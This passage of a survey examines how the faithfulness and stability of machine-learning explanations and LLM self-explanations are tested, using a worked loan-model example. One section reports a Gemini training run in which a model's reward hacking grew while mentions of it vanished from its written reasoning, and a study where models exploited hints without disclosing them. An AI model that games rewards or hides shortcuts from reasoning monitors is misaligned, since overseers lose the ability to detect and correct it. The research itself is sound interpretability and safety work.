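Suppose the loan model approves applicants who score at least 0.84. An applicant with an income of 0.8, savings of 0.5 and a credit history of 0.7 scores 0.69, so the model refuses her. The explanation "You would have qualified with savings of 0.9" is false, because that would raise her score only to 0.75. An income of 1.1 would have been enough, since it would raise her score to 0.87. An income of 10 would also have been enough, but telling her that would not help her much. Evaluators therefore measure how small the proposed change is, as well as whether it would reverse the decision.

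Kalyvas, Filandrianos and colleagues (2026), in *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs*, ran this test on ten models from the LLaMA-3 and Qwen-2.5 families, with 1 billion to more than 70 billion parameters. Each model first classified a text, then edited it as little as possible to reverse its own classification, and finally classified the edited version. One task was to decide whether a film review was positive, and the other was to judge how two sentences relate. The researchers measured faithfulness as the flip rate:

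flip rate = edits that changed the model's answer / all edits

Larger models did much better. The flip rate rose by about 12 percentage points with each doubling in size, after the researchers controlled for the dataset, model family and type of prompt. Six doublings, from 1 to 64 billion parameters, would add about 72 points, so the trend cannot continue much further before the flip rate reaches 100%. Larger models also made more of their edits in the passages that people had marked as evidence. Size was linked much more weakly to how closely the edited text resembled the original.

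Kalyvas and colleagues conclude that larger models are better at locating the evidence behind their own predictions. This is possible, but general skill at the task could produce the same result. Changing "awful" to "wonderful" in a film review will flip the answer of almost any competent classifier, so a model can write a successful edit without any insight into its own decisions. Testing each model's edits on the other models could separate the two explanations. If the edits flipped the other models' answers just as often, they would be weak evidence that a model has insight into its own decisions.

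Prompting the model to identify the key evidence for its answer before editing the text made the edits smaller and closer to the evidence that people had marked, but it lowered the flip rate. Measuring only agreement with people would therefore have favored the less faithful explanations. The prompt that kept the classification and the edit in a single conversation had the highest flip rate in 12 of 20 comparisons.

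Young found almost no link between model size and faithfulness, but this does not contradict Kalyvas and colleagues. Larger models have more of the skill needed to write an edit that works, but mentioning a hint takes hardly any skill, so how often a model mentions one probably depends more on its training than on its size.

### Predicting new answers from an explanation

In forward simulation, a second language model can replace the human participants who predict a model's output from an explanation, which is faster and cheaper. For example, the explanation "I refused the application because the income was below 1" implies that the first model would look more favourably on the same application with an income of 1.1.

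Kim, Mun and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Faithful Agentic XAI*, used this method on language models that explained the behaviour of other AI agents. These agents played Crafter, a survival game in which players gather materials and make tools. The researchers trained three agents with different preferences. One sought diamonds, one hoarded items, and one avoided attacking monsters. The language models then answered questions such as why an agent had made a pickaxe instead of a sword.

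A separate language model turned each explanation into five predictions, each naming a change to the game and the action the agent would then take. The researchers made each change, ran the agent and counted the correct predictions, so no language model decided whether a prediction was right.

| Source of the explanation | Share of predictions that were correct | Fluency |
|---|---|---|
| Dashboard showing the output of several explainers | 0.20 | 0.26 |
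| Language model alone | 0.14 | 0.99 |
| Language model that reviewed its own draft | 0.18 | 0.96 |
| Language model that tested its claims on the agent | 0.46 | 0.97 |

The language model's unaided explanations were almost perfectly fluent but less faithful than a hard-to-read dashboard. Asking it to reconsider its draft barely helped. The large improvement came from splitting the draft into separate claims, testing the doubtful ones by changing the game and running the agent, and removing those that failed.

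The best-scoring method has an advantage because it checks its claims with the same kind of experiment that produces the score. The predictions also differ between explanations, so an explanation with a few simple claims may have an easier test. Kim and colleagues therefore advise reading the score together with a measure of how informative the explanation is.

These language models were explaining a different system, so their scores do not carry over to self-explanations, but the method does, since an evaluator can run a language model on new inputs as easily as a game-playing agent. Kim and colleagues also point out that on familiar tasks, such as classifying people from a table of their characteristics, a language model can often predict the output from general knowledge without using the explanation. They chose agents with unusual preferences to make this harder. The same problem would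 affect tests of self-explanations, so those tests should include cases where the model does something unexpected, or where the evaluator can compare predictions made with and without the explanation.

### Training models to give faithful explanations

Cheah and colleagues used a version of the hint test to train two models with 8 billion parameters, Llama3.1-8B and Qwen3-8B. They inserted either a single word or a phrase such as "My teacher believes the answer is A" into each question and recorded whether the answer changed. The model then explained its answer. It received a reward if it mentioned an insertion that had changed the answer, or left out one that had not:

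reward = 1 if the insertion was both influential and mentioned, or neither; otherwise 0

By design, half of the insertions in the training data were influential, so a model that mentioned every insertion or none would have earned the reward only half the time.

For inserted words, the correlation between influence and mention rose from near zero to 0.536 for Llama and 0.404 for Qwen. The improvement carried over to question sets kept out of training, where the correlation was as high as 0.691, but hardly carried over to other kinds of insertion. After training on single words, Llama had a correlation of 0.178 on phrases about other people's opinions. Training Llama on the phrases did not help with single words, and Qwen's improvement did not transfer in either direction. A developer would therefore have to anticipate the kinds of influence that matter, which is difficult because the most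 worrying ones are those nobody has thought of.

A second experiment tested separately whether models could detect an influence and whether they would disclose it. The researchers trained the models to answer yes or no when asked whether an insertion had changed their answer. For inserted words, the correlation between these replies and whether the answer had actually changed rose to 0.537 for Llama and 0.552 for Qwen. But when asked to explain an answer, the same models still often gave generic explanations and denied that the word had any effect. This is some evidence against the view that a model cannot have any information about what drives its answers, though the models may only have learned which kinds of words tend to change answers.

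These results call for some caution. For opinion phrases, the paper gives the same pair of scores, 0.664 and 0.607, for both kinds of training, which is probably a reporting error. The researchers also determined which insertions were influential before training and did not update these labels as the models changed, so part of the improvement may come from changes in the models' answers rather than better explanations. The models also learned to write shorter explanations, especially when they didn't mention the insertion. Shorter explanations are less likely to mention something irrelevant, but they also give the reader less information.

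In *Position*, Pres, Li and colleagues (2026) argue that developers should train more generally for agreement between models' behaviour and their descriptions of it. They distinguish between changing the description to fit the behaviour and the reverse. If a lender's model uses applicants' postcodes but writes that it ignores them, the lender could train it either to report using them or to stop using them. Both would make its explanations more faithful, but only the second would change who gets a loan.

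Training can also make explanations less faithful. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a case at Google in which a penalty for shortcuts reached a model's written reasoning. The shortcuts were cases of reward hacking, in which a model gets a good score in training without doing the task as intended. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) reports that terms related to hacking became 61% less frequent in the reasoning over the course of training, while signs of hacking in the model's solutions increased by 26%. The share of hacks that the reasoning did not mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. This was a small training run and was not part of any model that Google released.

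If the number of hacks rose by the same 26%, then for every 100 hacks at the start, 11 of them silent, there were 126 at the end, 46 of them silent. Anyone who monitored only the reasoning would have thought the problem was shrinking. In a comparable run without access to the model's reasoning, references to hacking stayed roughly constant, which suggests that the penalty caused the drop. This is a single comparison between small runs, but the result is to be expected, because a model can avoid such a penalty either by not taking shortcuts or by not writing about them, and it loses nothing by leaving them out.

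Cheah and colleagues' reward does not have this weakness, because it penalises a model for not mentioning an insertion that affected its answer. But it requires researchers to know what influenced the answer, which they can only do if they planted the influence themselves. Chen and colleagues found a similar gap between what models used and what they mentioned when they rewarded models only for their final answers. Training made the models exploit hints more often, but they mentioned this in their reasoning less than 2% of the time.

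Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes Google's figures and reports that Gemini models generally have more control over the content of their written reasoning than OpenAI's models do. More control could make it easier for a model to omit a shortcut from that reasoning when training favours the omission.

### Randomness, wording and background knowledge

Herrewijnen and colleagues think researchers should keep studying the faithfulness of self-explanations, but consider the existing tests unsuitable. They argue that language models violate each of the three assumptions that Jacovi and Goldberg identified. A model can give different answers to the same question, so a changed answer may be due to chance. It can react to trivial changes in wording, even a missing comma, so inputs that look alike to people may not be alike to the model. And it can answer from background knowledge,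 for example by predicting a review's sentiment after someone has deleted every word that expresses it.

Random answer changes would make hint tests underestimate faithfulness, because an explanation cannot acknowledge a hint that had no effect. In Young's data, moving the wrong answer to the top of the list switched only 186 of 5,976 answers to that option, and that count would include random switches. So chance probably accounts for no more than about 190 of the changes for each of the other hints. If 190 changes per hint were random and none acknowledged the hint, removing them would raise the overall acknowledgment rate from 69.7% to about 77%. The rate for the hint about an earlier conversation would rise more, from 35.5% to about 50%, because that hint changed few answers. Randomness is therefore a serious concern for weak hints but not for strong ones. Evaluators can measure it directly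 by asking each question several times without a hint.

The objection about wording has more support. DeepSeek-R1's score nearly doubled between two studies that worded their hints differently, although the studies also differed in other ways. The prompts that Kalyvas and colleagues compared also led to different flip rates. (Whether the explanation itself changes with the wording is a question of stability.) A single percentage therefore cannot describe how faithful a model is in general. Comparisons between models are more reliable if every model gets the same questions and hints, but another set of hints could still produce a different ranking.

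Background knowledge is a problem for tests that delete part of the input, but much less so for hint tests. It cannot explain why a model switches to a randomly chosen wrong answer when a hint says a professor recommends it. Herrewijnen and colleagues accept that when deleting the words an explanation names changes nothing, this can be evidence that the explanation is unfaithful. Background knowledge is a bigger problem for tests based on flipped edits or predictions, because both the model and the evaluator can succeed by knowing the task well.

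They also warn that artificial inputs may contain patterns that let a model do well on the test without revealing its real reasoning. Hints about answer keys and automated graders are artificial. But a study by Arcuschin and colleagues, which Young cites, found that written reasoning is often unfaithful in more natural settings too, so artificial hints are not the only cause.

None of these objections covers the largest discrepancy in Young's results. For the professor hint, two methods of reading the same explanations produced rates of 53.9% and 97.3%. Repeating or rewording the questions would not fix that. Researchers first have to agree on what counts as acknowledging an influence, and then check their automated judges against careful human readings. People can do these readings reliably because they only have to judge what is written, not how the model reasoned.

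### Judging explanations by their usefulness

Because faithfulness is hard to test, Herrewijnen and colleagues want researchers to also evaluate actionability, which is how well an explanation helps people make informed decisions and act on them. They call it "a necessary complement to faithfulness, not a substitute for it". For instance, a language model could put another explainer's output into plain language, or set out the evidence for and against several diagnoses and leave the decision to a doctor.

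*When Do Explanations Help In-Context Learning?* (Dhaini, Dejl and colleagues, 2026) suggests that more faithful explanations are not always more useful. The study tested whether adding explanations to the worked examples in a prompt helped models answer new questions more accurately. Choosing the most faithful self-explanations improved accuracy only slightly on average and sometimes reduced it. The two faithfulness metrics often disagreed about which explanations to choose. Explanations written by a model other than the one answering the questions were often among the most helpful. The study measured usefulness to models, not people, but its results are a reason not to treat usefulness as evidence of faithfulness.

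Herrewijnen and colleagues hold that nobody can safely act on an unfaithful explanation, but they also recommend treating self-explanations as arguments for people to evaluate, not as accounts of how the model reasoned. Both can be right for different uses. A doctor can check an argument for a diagnosis against the patient's test results, and the argument may be valuable however the model produced it. A rejected loan applicant cannot check the stated reason in this way, because it is a claim about the lender's model. If the rejection letter gives her savings as the reason, the only way to check this is to change the savings figure and run the model again.

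## Measuring stability

To measure stability, an evaluator changes something that should not matter and compares the explanations before and after. She may change the input slightly, run the same explainer again, retrain the model, switch to another explainer or reword a prompt. An explainer can be stable in one of these ways and unstable in another. The gradient, for example, gives the same feature scores for a loan applicant every time it runs, but it can give very different scores for another applicant with almost identical finances.

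### Small changes to the input

Four measures are commonly used. In the formulas, E(x) is the explanation for input x, and x′ is another input within a chosen radius of x. "Distance" usually means the straight-line distance between two lists of numbers.

max-sensitivity = largest distance between E(x) and E(x′)

local Lipschitz ratio = largest value of (distance between E(x) and E(x′)) / (distance between x and x′)

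relative stability = largest value of (percentage change in E) / (percentage change in x)

average sensitivity = average distance between E(x) and E(x′), over randomly chosen x′

On all four, a lower value means a more stable explanation.

Suppose one loan applicant has an income of 1.01 and savings of 1, and another has an income of 1 and savings of 1.01. Both have a credit history of 1, and both score 0.906. In the order income, savings, credit history, the gradient is (0.6, 0, 0.3) for the first and (0, 0.6, 0.3) for the second. These explanations are 0.85 apart and the applicants are 0.014 apart, a ratio of 60. The first applicant's worst neighbour is even closer. If her income fell and her savings rose by just over 0.005 each, her savings would exceed her income, the gradient would switch to (0, 0.6, 0.3), and the ratio would be almost 120.

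The results for the first applicant depend on the radius:

| Radius | Max-sensitivity | Local Lipschitz ratio | Average sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.005 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.01 | 0.85 | 120 | 0.05 |
| 0.1 | 0.85 | 120 | 0.38 |

At the smallest radius the gradient looks perfectly stable, because no neighbour has more savings than income. *When Can You Trust Your Explanations?* (2024) likewise warns that how an evaluator generates neighbours strongly influences the result.

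Yeh and colleagues introduced max-sensitivity, which an evaluator can estimate by sampling random inputs near the original. It is finite as long as the scores are. However, a jump of 0.85 in the scores counts the same whether the input had to change a lot or hardly at all.

The ratio does take that into account. *On the Robustness of Interpretability Methods* (Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola, 2018) proposed it as a local version of Lipschitz continuity, a mathematical limit on how fast a function can change. However, the ratio can grow without bound. For an applicant with an income of 1.0001 and savings of 1, it is about 12,000, although the gradient jumps by the same 0.85 as before. The same can happen in neural networks built from ReLUs, very common components whose gradient changes abruptly.

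The ratio also takes a lot of computation, because every neighbour needs its own explanation. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola searched for the worst neighbour using at most 200 explanations per input, or 40 for the slower explainers LIME and SHAP. A search can miss the worst neighbour, so the true ratio may be higher than the estimate, and the lower limit may have made LIME and SHAP look more stable than they are. Even so, these two were generally less stable than the gradient-based explainers. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola set no threshold for an acceptable ratio and used the ratio only to compare explainers.

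Some features, such as categories, cannot change by a small amount. For a dataset about criminal defendants with categorical features, Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola therefore took the neighbours from about 600 real test cases. This avoids impossible inputs, but it can't be used to measure stability for a defendant who has no close match in the data.

Relative stability accounts for differences of scale. An explainer that multiplied all its scores by 100 would convey the same information, but its results on the other three measures would be 100 times worse. *Rethinking Stability for Attribution-based Explanations* (Agarwal, Johnson and colleagues, 2022) therefore compares percentage changes. This causes a problem when a score is 0, as it is for the first applicant's savings, because any increase from 0 is infinitely large as a percentage.

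Agarwal and colleagues also propose dividing by the change in the model's output, or in its internal representation of the input, instead of the change in the input. Using the internal representation requires access to the model's internals, but it can show that a change in the explanation was justified. Suppose the lender's program computes the larger amount as savings plus any excess of income over savings. Between the two applicants, the excess falls from 0.01 to 0, a change of 100%, so a large change in the explanation is less suspicious.

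Bhatt, Weller and Moura proposed average sensitivity in *Evaluating and Aggregating Feature-based Model Explanations* (2020). This measure can hide rare jumps in the explanation. At a radius of 0.01, the first applicant's average sensitivity is only 0.05, although about 6% of the applicant's neighbours get the other explanation.

A cleaner test changes the input in a way that cannot affect the model's calculation. Suppose the lender adds 1 to every recorded amount and adjusts the formula to compensate. Every applicant's score stays the same, and so does the gradient. But some explainers multiply the gradient by the input, and their explanation for the first applicant would change from (0.606, 0, 0.3) to (1.206, 0, 0.6). Since the model's scores are the same, the explainer must be causing the change. An explainer whose output stays the same under this test has the property that Subhash and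 colleagues list as input invariance.

### Comparing heatmaps and attacking them

Straight-line distance is only one way to compare explanations. The two applicants' gradients look more or less alike depending on the comparison:

| Comparison | Result |
|---|---|
| Straight-line distance (0 means identical) | 0.85 |
| Cosine similarity (1 means the same proportions) | 0.2 |
| Rank correlation (1 means the same order, −1 the reverse) | −1 |
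| Overlap between the top two features | 50% |

Rank-based comparisons suit people who read only the first few reasons. But these comparisons can exaggerate instability, because two features with scores of 0.301 and 0.300 may swap places after a negligible change.

Attackers can target any of these comparisons. In *Interpretation of Neural Networks is Fragile*, Ghorbani, Abid and Zou (2017) altered images step by step to change the heatmap as much as possible, while keeping the alterations tiny and the predicted label the same. Subhash and colleagues describe three versions of the attack. One lowers the scores of the pixels that ranked highest, another raises the scores in a region the attacker chooses, and the third moves the heatmap's centre of mass. The attacks worked on the gradient, Integrated Gradients and DeepLIFT explainers.

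*Seven Myths in Machine Learning Research* (2019) gives an intuition for why this is possible. An ordinary attack on a classifier pushes an image across the boundary between two classes, while an attack on the explanation moves the image along the boundary, where the label stays the same but the gradient can change direction.

Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola found a similar case with a photograph of a bull mastiff. The heatmap changed drastically even though the model's probability for the right breed only went from 0.7308 to 0.7307. Attacks like these prove that similar inputs can get very different explanations, but they don't show that ordinary users will come across such inputs. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola also added random noise to handwritten digits, without searching for the worst case, and the explanations still varied considerably.

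### Why a faithful explanation may have to change

Both loan applicants' gradients are correct, because the model scores one applicant on income and the other on savings. An explainer that gave both applicants the same attributions would be more stable, but it would be wrong about the effect of small changes for at least one of them.

Yeh and colleagues point out that the most stable explanation is a constant one. A lender that printed "credit history matters" in every letter would get a perfect result on all four measures but tell applicants almost nothing. A constant explanation is sometimes right, however. If the lender added up the three features with fixed weights, the gradient would be the same for every applicant. Both explanations would get a perfect stability score, so the score means little without a measure of faithfulness.

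Instability can still be a sign of unfaithfulness. Yeh and colleagues show that if an explanation changes much more than the model does around some input, its infidelity must be high somewhere nearby. Suppose both applicants' incomes fall by 0.1. The first applicant's score drops by 0.006 and the second's stays the same, but the gradients predict drops of 0.06 and 0. The predictions are ten times as far apart as the actual changes, so they can't both be right. The gradient is therefore too unstable to predict large changes reliably, although it predicts small ones exactly.

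*Evaluating Local Explanations using White-box Models* (2021) offers some evidence that a less stable explainer can be more accurate. The study tested three explainers on logistic regression and naive Bayes, two models simple enough to provide reference explanations. LIME appeared to be the least stable of the three, but its scores were the closest to the reference on two measures of similarity.

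### Separating an unstable explainer from an unstable model

If a small change to an image alters the model's output, a faithful explanation should probably change too. Kiourti, Singh and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Robustness*, argue that many stability tests therefore blame explainers for weaknesses of the model. Their measure, Output Similarity-based Robustness (OSR), compares explanations only between inputs that the model scores alike:

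OSR = average distance between E(x) and E(x′), over inputs x′ that are close to x and get a similar score for the predicted class

Near-copies of an image that keep the same label and a similar score are hard to find by adding noise. In one example, random noise of up to 0.05 per pixel made the model misclassify about half of the altered images, and noise of up to 0.06 made it misclassify 85%. Kiourti and colleagues instead trained a small generative network for each image, which produced such near-copies.

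To test the measure, they trained one good and one poor model on each of three image datasets. On CIFAR-10, the good model was 83.9% accurate and the poor one 56.9%. They reasoned that a measure of explainers should rank them in the same order for both models. The ranking by ordinary sensitivity changed between the good and poor models. For example, Integrated Gradients was last for the good CIFAR-10 model and fourth for the poor one. The ranking by OSR was the same for both models on every dataset.

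This improves on tests that ignore the model's output, but similar outputs can come from different reasoning. The two loan applicants have identical scores, so OSR would count the gradient's correct switch from income to savings as instability.

The consistent rankings may also have a simpler cause. OSR uses plain distance, so an explainer that produces small numbers will tend to look stable on any model. Kiourti and colleagues also set a generous limit on the difference in score, letting the raw score for the predicted class differ by up to 5. In a model with two classes, that could be the difference between 99.3% confidence and 50%.

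### When smoothing helps

An unstable explainer becomes more stable if it averages its explanations over many slightly altered copies of the input. SmoothGrad does this with random noise. One might expect the result to be less faithful, since it mixes in explanations of other inputs, but Yeh and colleagues prove that it can be more faithful:

infidelity after smoothing ≤ C2 / (1 − 2√C1) × average infidelity of the neighbours' explanations

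C1 is small when the model's response to perturbations varies little across the neighbourhood, relative to the size of the explanations' errors. C2 is small when those errors cancel out, with some scores too high and others too low. Smoothing therefore helps when the model is steady and the explanations are noisy. For instance, if C1 is 0.04, the bound is C2 / 0.6, so smoothing beats the neighbours' average whenever C2 is below 0.6. The theorem as printed allows C1 up to 0.71, but the bound only works when C1 is below 0.25, because the denominator reaches zero at 0.25.

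For the loan model, averaging the gradient over everyone within 0.1 of each applicant gives about (0.33, 0.27, 0.3) for the first and (0.27, 0.33, 0.3) for the second. The ratio for the pair falls from 60 to about 6. This smoothing halves infidelity, from 0.00146 to 0.00073, if the evaluator measures it by lowering either income or savings by 0.1. With steps of 0.005, smoothing raises infidelity from 0 to 0.0000018. The smoothed explanation predicts the effects of large changes better, but it wrongly implies that slightly higher savings would help the first applicant.

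In experiments on handwritten digits, smoothing cut the gradient's max-sensitivity from 0.56 to 0.28 and its infidelity from 2.38 to 1.89. Smoothing made neither measure worse for any explainer or dataset that Yeh and colleagues tried. They write that it improved both measures in every case, but in their results the gradient's max-sensitivity stayed at 1.15 on CIFAR-10, and Guided Backprop's infidelity stayed at 0.15 on ImageNet.

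Smoothing does not fully remove the conflict. On ImageNet, the Square explainer had both the lowest infidelity (0.04) and the highest max-sensitivity (1.33).

Kiourti and colleagues, however, found that SmoothGrad was the second most stable explainer in their comparison but had the lowest fidelity, and they ask whether there is a trade-off between stability and fidelity. Their fidelity test replaces a random set of pixels with a baseline and checks whether the sum of the pixels' scores tracks the fall in output. The effect of removing a pixel depends on its value as well as on the gradient, so this test favours explainers that multiply the two, such as Integrated Gradients. SmoothGrad doesn't multiply by the pixel value, which means its low fidelity may have little to do with smoothing. Yeh and colleagues recommend comparing the two kinds of explainer separately. A fairer test compares each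 explainer with its own smoothed version, as they did.

A surrogate can also be trained to be stable. Lakkaraju et al. (2020), in *Robust and Stable Black Box Explanations*, fit the surrogate to perform as well as possible on whichever altered version of the data it handles worst. They report much better stability with no loss of fidelity on the original data. This is plausible when several surrogates imitate the model about equally well, because choosing the most stable one then sacrifices little fidelity.

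### Explaining the model or the world

How stable an explanation should be depends partly on its purpose. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola imagine an image classifier that relies on the object in the picture and, in some images, on background noise. A developer tracing an error needs the explanation to show the effect of the noise. Someone who wants to understand the objects needs it to show the influences that hold across similar images, and for that purpose the explanation should perhaps be even more stable than the model.

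Hancox-Li (2020) develops this remark into an argument in *Robustness in Machine Learning Explanations*. Scientists have long treated a result as more likely to be real if it holds up when the data and the method change, and Hancox-Li holds that the same applies to explanations. One reason is measurement error. If the lender recorded the first applicant's income as 1.01 but it was really 0.99, the gradient would indicate the wrong feature.

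The other main reason is that independent methods are unlikely to make the same mistake. If three such methods each have a 20% chance of being wrong, the chance that all three are wrong is 0.8%. This calculation applies less well to explainers, because they often share assumptions and explain models trained on the same data. If the data are biased, the explainers may all agree on a pattern that does not exist outside the dataset.

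An economist using the loan model to study who repays loans would do better to conclude that people with more income or savings are safer borrowers, which holds for both applicants. She should not conclude that savings are irrelevant for people whose incomes are 1% higher. But an applicant who wants to know how this lender scored her needs the exact rule, including the point where it switches.

Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola think unstable explanations may be good enough for developers who are debugging a model. Hancox-Li replies that developers also want to improve their models, and that a stable pattern is a better guide to which data to collect or which features to combine. Both are right, because debugging and improving a model are different tasks. A developer trying to find out why a model failed on one image may need exactly the unstable detail that a scientist would ignore.

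### Running the same explainer again

Many explainers use random samples, so they can give different scores for the same model and input. LIME fits its surrogate to randomly altered copies of the input. SHAP estimates Shapley values from a sample of the possible groups of features, because there are usually too many to try them all.

Suppose an applicant has an income of 1.2, savings of 1 and a credit history of 0.5, and the explainer estimates her Shapley values by adding features to a baseline of 0 in random orders. Income adds 0.72 to the score if it comes before savings and 0.12 if it comes after. Savings add 0.6 if they come first and nothing otherwise. The exact values are 0.42 for income, 0.30 for savings and 0.15 for credit history. But a run that happens to draw too many orders with savings first will overrate savings:

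| Random orders per run | Typical error in income's score | Runs that rank savings above income |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.095 | 17% |
| 100 | 0.030 | 2% |
| 1,000 | 0.009 | almost none |

Conti, Parafita and Brando (2026), in *Measuring Explainer Stability via Attribution Separability*, use repeated runs to find out how much of a ranking is reliable. They run the explainer 50 times on the same input, estimate the distribution of each feature's scores, and measure how well two features' distributions are separated:

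separation = 1 − (area the two distributions share) / (area they cover together)

A value of 1 means the distributions do not overlap, and 0 means they are identical. An explanation is k-stable if k is the largest number of top features that are all separated from one another by at least a chosen threshold, which Conti and colleagues set at 0.9. If the scores follow bell curves of equal width, a separation of 0.9 requires their averages to be about 2.7 standard deviations apart. Under the same assumption, the separation between the applicant's income and savings scores is about 0.64 with 10 orders per run and 0.98 with 100, so only the runs with 100 orders are enough to trust that income ranks first.

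Conti and colleagues compared LIME, SHAP, a third explainer called DiCE and random scores on four tabular datasets, covering customers, diabetes, heart disease and mobile phones. With a random forest as the model, SHAP was at least as k-stable as LIME for every case in two of the datasets, where it had used enough samples for its scores to be practically identical each time. In the other two, it was at least as k-stable for 74% and 96% of cases. An explainer's k-stability therefore depends partly on how much computation the user allows, and the easiest way to improve a poor result may be to take more samples.

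A group of features can be reliable even when their ranking within the group is not. On the customer data, LIME's top six features were clearly separated from the rest in about 60% of cases, but its top four were in only about 30%. A lender with these results could defend a list of six factors more easily than a list of four.

An explainer may also have low k-stability without being flawed. If two features are equally important, no number of runs will put them in a reliable order. Conversely, Conti and colleagues acknowledge that a completely unfaithful explainer can get a perfect result by producing the same wrong scores every time.

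### Retrained models and different explainers

Retraining changes the model as well as the explanation. In *RoSHAP*, Xiang, Shi and colleagues (2026) used data on the activity of 7,129 genes in 72 leukaemia patients. They split the data into training and test sets in three ways and trained a model on each split. All three models classified their test patients perfectly, but SHAP's top three genes differed between them. SHAP may have described each model faithfully, since many genes can carry the same information. A laboratory choosing genes for expensive follow-up tests still needs to know which would rank highly again after retraining.

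Xiang and colleagues repeatedly draw a random sample of the data, train a new model on it and compute SHAP scores for the cases left out. For each feature, they add up the sizes of its scores in each run and combine the totals from all the runs:

RoSHAP = (1 − share of runs in which the total is 0) × (median of the nonzero totals)² / standard deviation of the totals

A feature with a median of 10, a standard deviation of 2 and no zeros scores 50. One with the same median but a standard deviation of 5 and zeros in 20% of runs scores 16. The ranking thus favours consistently important features over those that are only sometimes important.

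In a simulation with 1,000 features, of which only 10 carried information, RoSHAP ranked 8 of the 10 in its top 12, whether it used 1,000 runs or 10. The extra runs mainly helped with the weakest features. The lowest-ranked informative feature came 85th after 1,000 runs and 317th after 10. An ordinary SHAP analysis of a single model gave the strongest feature a score of zero and ranked it 669th.

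If that model did not use the feature, the zero was faithful. RoSHAP instead measures which features models tend to use when trained on similar data. That is what the laboratory needs to know, but a patient who wants to know why one model classified her as it did needs the ordinary explanation of that model.

Hancox-Li calls the same problem the "Rashomon effect", in which many models are about equally accurate but work differently. Dong and Rudin studied such a set of models that predict whether defendants will reoffend, and found that criminal history was less important in models where race was more important. Someone who examined only one model could truthfully report that it hardly used race, and readers could wrongly conclude that race hardly mattered in the data. Hancox-Li also sees a moral hazard, because an organisation could pick whichever accurate model has the most acceptable explanation.

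Different explainers can also disagree about one fixed model. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola found that LIME and SHAP were each stable for a simple linear classifier, but on a small neural network their explanations varied between neighbouring inputs and were often inconsistent with each other. Two explainers can disagree and both be correct if they measure different things. For the applicant with an income of 1.01, savings of 1 and a credit history of 1, the gradient is (0.6, 0, 0.3), while the Shapley values with a baseline of 0 are (0.306, 0.3, 0.3). The gradient correctly gives the effect of tiny changes, and the Shapley values correctly divide up the effect of the whole amounts. An evaluator should therefore check that two explainers measure the same thing before treating their disagreement as instability.

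Explanations built from learned features can also be unstable because training can produce different features each time. Korznikov and colleagues found that sparse autoencoders can reproduce the data well while missing most of the true features, so two autoencoders with different random starting points could perform equally well but learn largely different features. An evaluator can check for this by matching each feature from one autoencoder to the most similar feature from the other and counting the close matches. A feature that only one autoencoder learns is weak evidence about how the model works.

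### Changing only the wording

A language model's account of itself may depend on irrelevant wording. Szeider (2026) tested this in *LLM Self-Explanations Fail Semantic Invariance* with four leading models as of October 2025. Each model was given an impossible task, submitting data to a system that rejected every attempt for a new reason. With every action, the model had to describe its current state and rate it from 1 ("at ease") to 7 ("maximum distress"). Szeider treats these ratings only as outputs and makes no claim about whether the models feel anything.

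In one condition, the model could also use a tool that supposedly reset its "internal processing state" and relieved "strain". In the other, it could use a tool that checked the system's status. Neither tool did anything to the task. Szeider compared the model's rating when it used the tool with its rating at the next action:

| Model | Average change after the "reset" tool | Average change after the status tool |
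|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | −0.38 | −0.08 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | −1.48 | 0.00 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | −1.52 | −0.30 |
| Grok 4 | −1.38 | −0.57 |

The comparison with the status tool is important because a model may use any tool when its rating is unusually high, and the rating might then have fallen anyway. Szeider concludes that all four models failed the test. The evidence is strong for Claude and reasonable for Gemini, although each used the status tool only about ten times. The difference between the tools was of borderline statistical significance for Grok and not significant for GPT-5.1. GPT-5.1's rating also had less room to fall, since it averaged only about 2 before the model used the "reset" tool.

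The tool's description mattered most. When Szeider kept the soothing description but made the tool's reply neutral, ratings fell by 1.29 on average, about as much as with the original tool. Telling the models to ignore soothing language and rate only their progress on the task did not stop the drop for Gemini or Grok. Claude never used the tool after that instruction.

Szeider considers two interpretations. The models may have written what fits a story about relief, in which case the ratings were unfaithful. Or the description may have changed something inside the models, much as a placebo can change how a patient feels, and the ratings may have reflected that change accurately. The experiment cannot distinguish between them. In either case, the ratings are little help to a developer who monitors an AI agent and wants to know how the task is going.

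The test covers reports about a model's state, but it is easy to adapt to explanations of its answers. A lender could add an irrelevant sentence to an application, such as "Our new fairness system has checked this case", or reword the request for an explanation. It would then count how often the stated reasons changed in cases where the decision stayed the same. It would also need to run the original prompt several times, because a language model's reasons can vary by chance. Even then, a change in the reasons would not prove that the explanation was unfaithful, since the added sentence might have altered how the model reached the same decision. A model that gave credit history as the reason for every refusal would also pass easily, even if other factors had decided some cases.

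## Translucence and how to test whether an explanation shows its limits

An explanation can be faithful and still mislead someone who applies it too widely. "Savings don't matter" is true for the applicant with an income of 1.01 and savings of 1, but false for the applicant with an income of 1 and savings of 1.01. A translucent explanation would show both of them where the statement stops being true.

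### An older word with a different meaning

Translucency comes from research in the 1990s on rule extraction, which turns a trained neural network into if-then rules. Andrews, Diederich and Tickle proposed a taxonomy of these methods in 1995, and translucency was one of its five criteria. It describes how far a method looks inside the network. El Mekkaoui, Benabbou and Berrado (2023), in *Rule-Extraction Methods from Feedforward Neural Networks*, define its three classes:

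- Pedagogical methods treat the network as a black box and look for rules that link its inputs to its outputs.
- Decompositional methods extract rules for each unit inside the network, then combine them.
- Eclectic methods examine the units but produce rules that link inputs directly to outputs.

Al Iqbal (2011), in *Eclectic Extraction of Propositional Rules from Neural Networks*, calls translucency the most important of the five criteria because it defines the approach an algorithm takes.

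A method with high translucency can still produce an explanation that hides its limits. For example, a decompositional method could find the max function in the lender's program and tell the applicant only that her savings don't matter. A pedagogical method that only ran the program on many applicants could add that this holds only while her income exceeds her savings.

The similar names have caused some confusion. Liao and colleagues cite Carvalho, Pereira and Cardoso's *Machine Learning Interpretability* (2019) as the source for their definition of translucence, but that survey defines translucency in the old sense. Two other properties in the survey come closer to translucence. Representativeness is how many cases an explanation covers, and novelty is whether the case being explained lies far from the training data, where the explanation may be useless.

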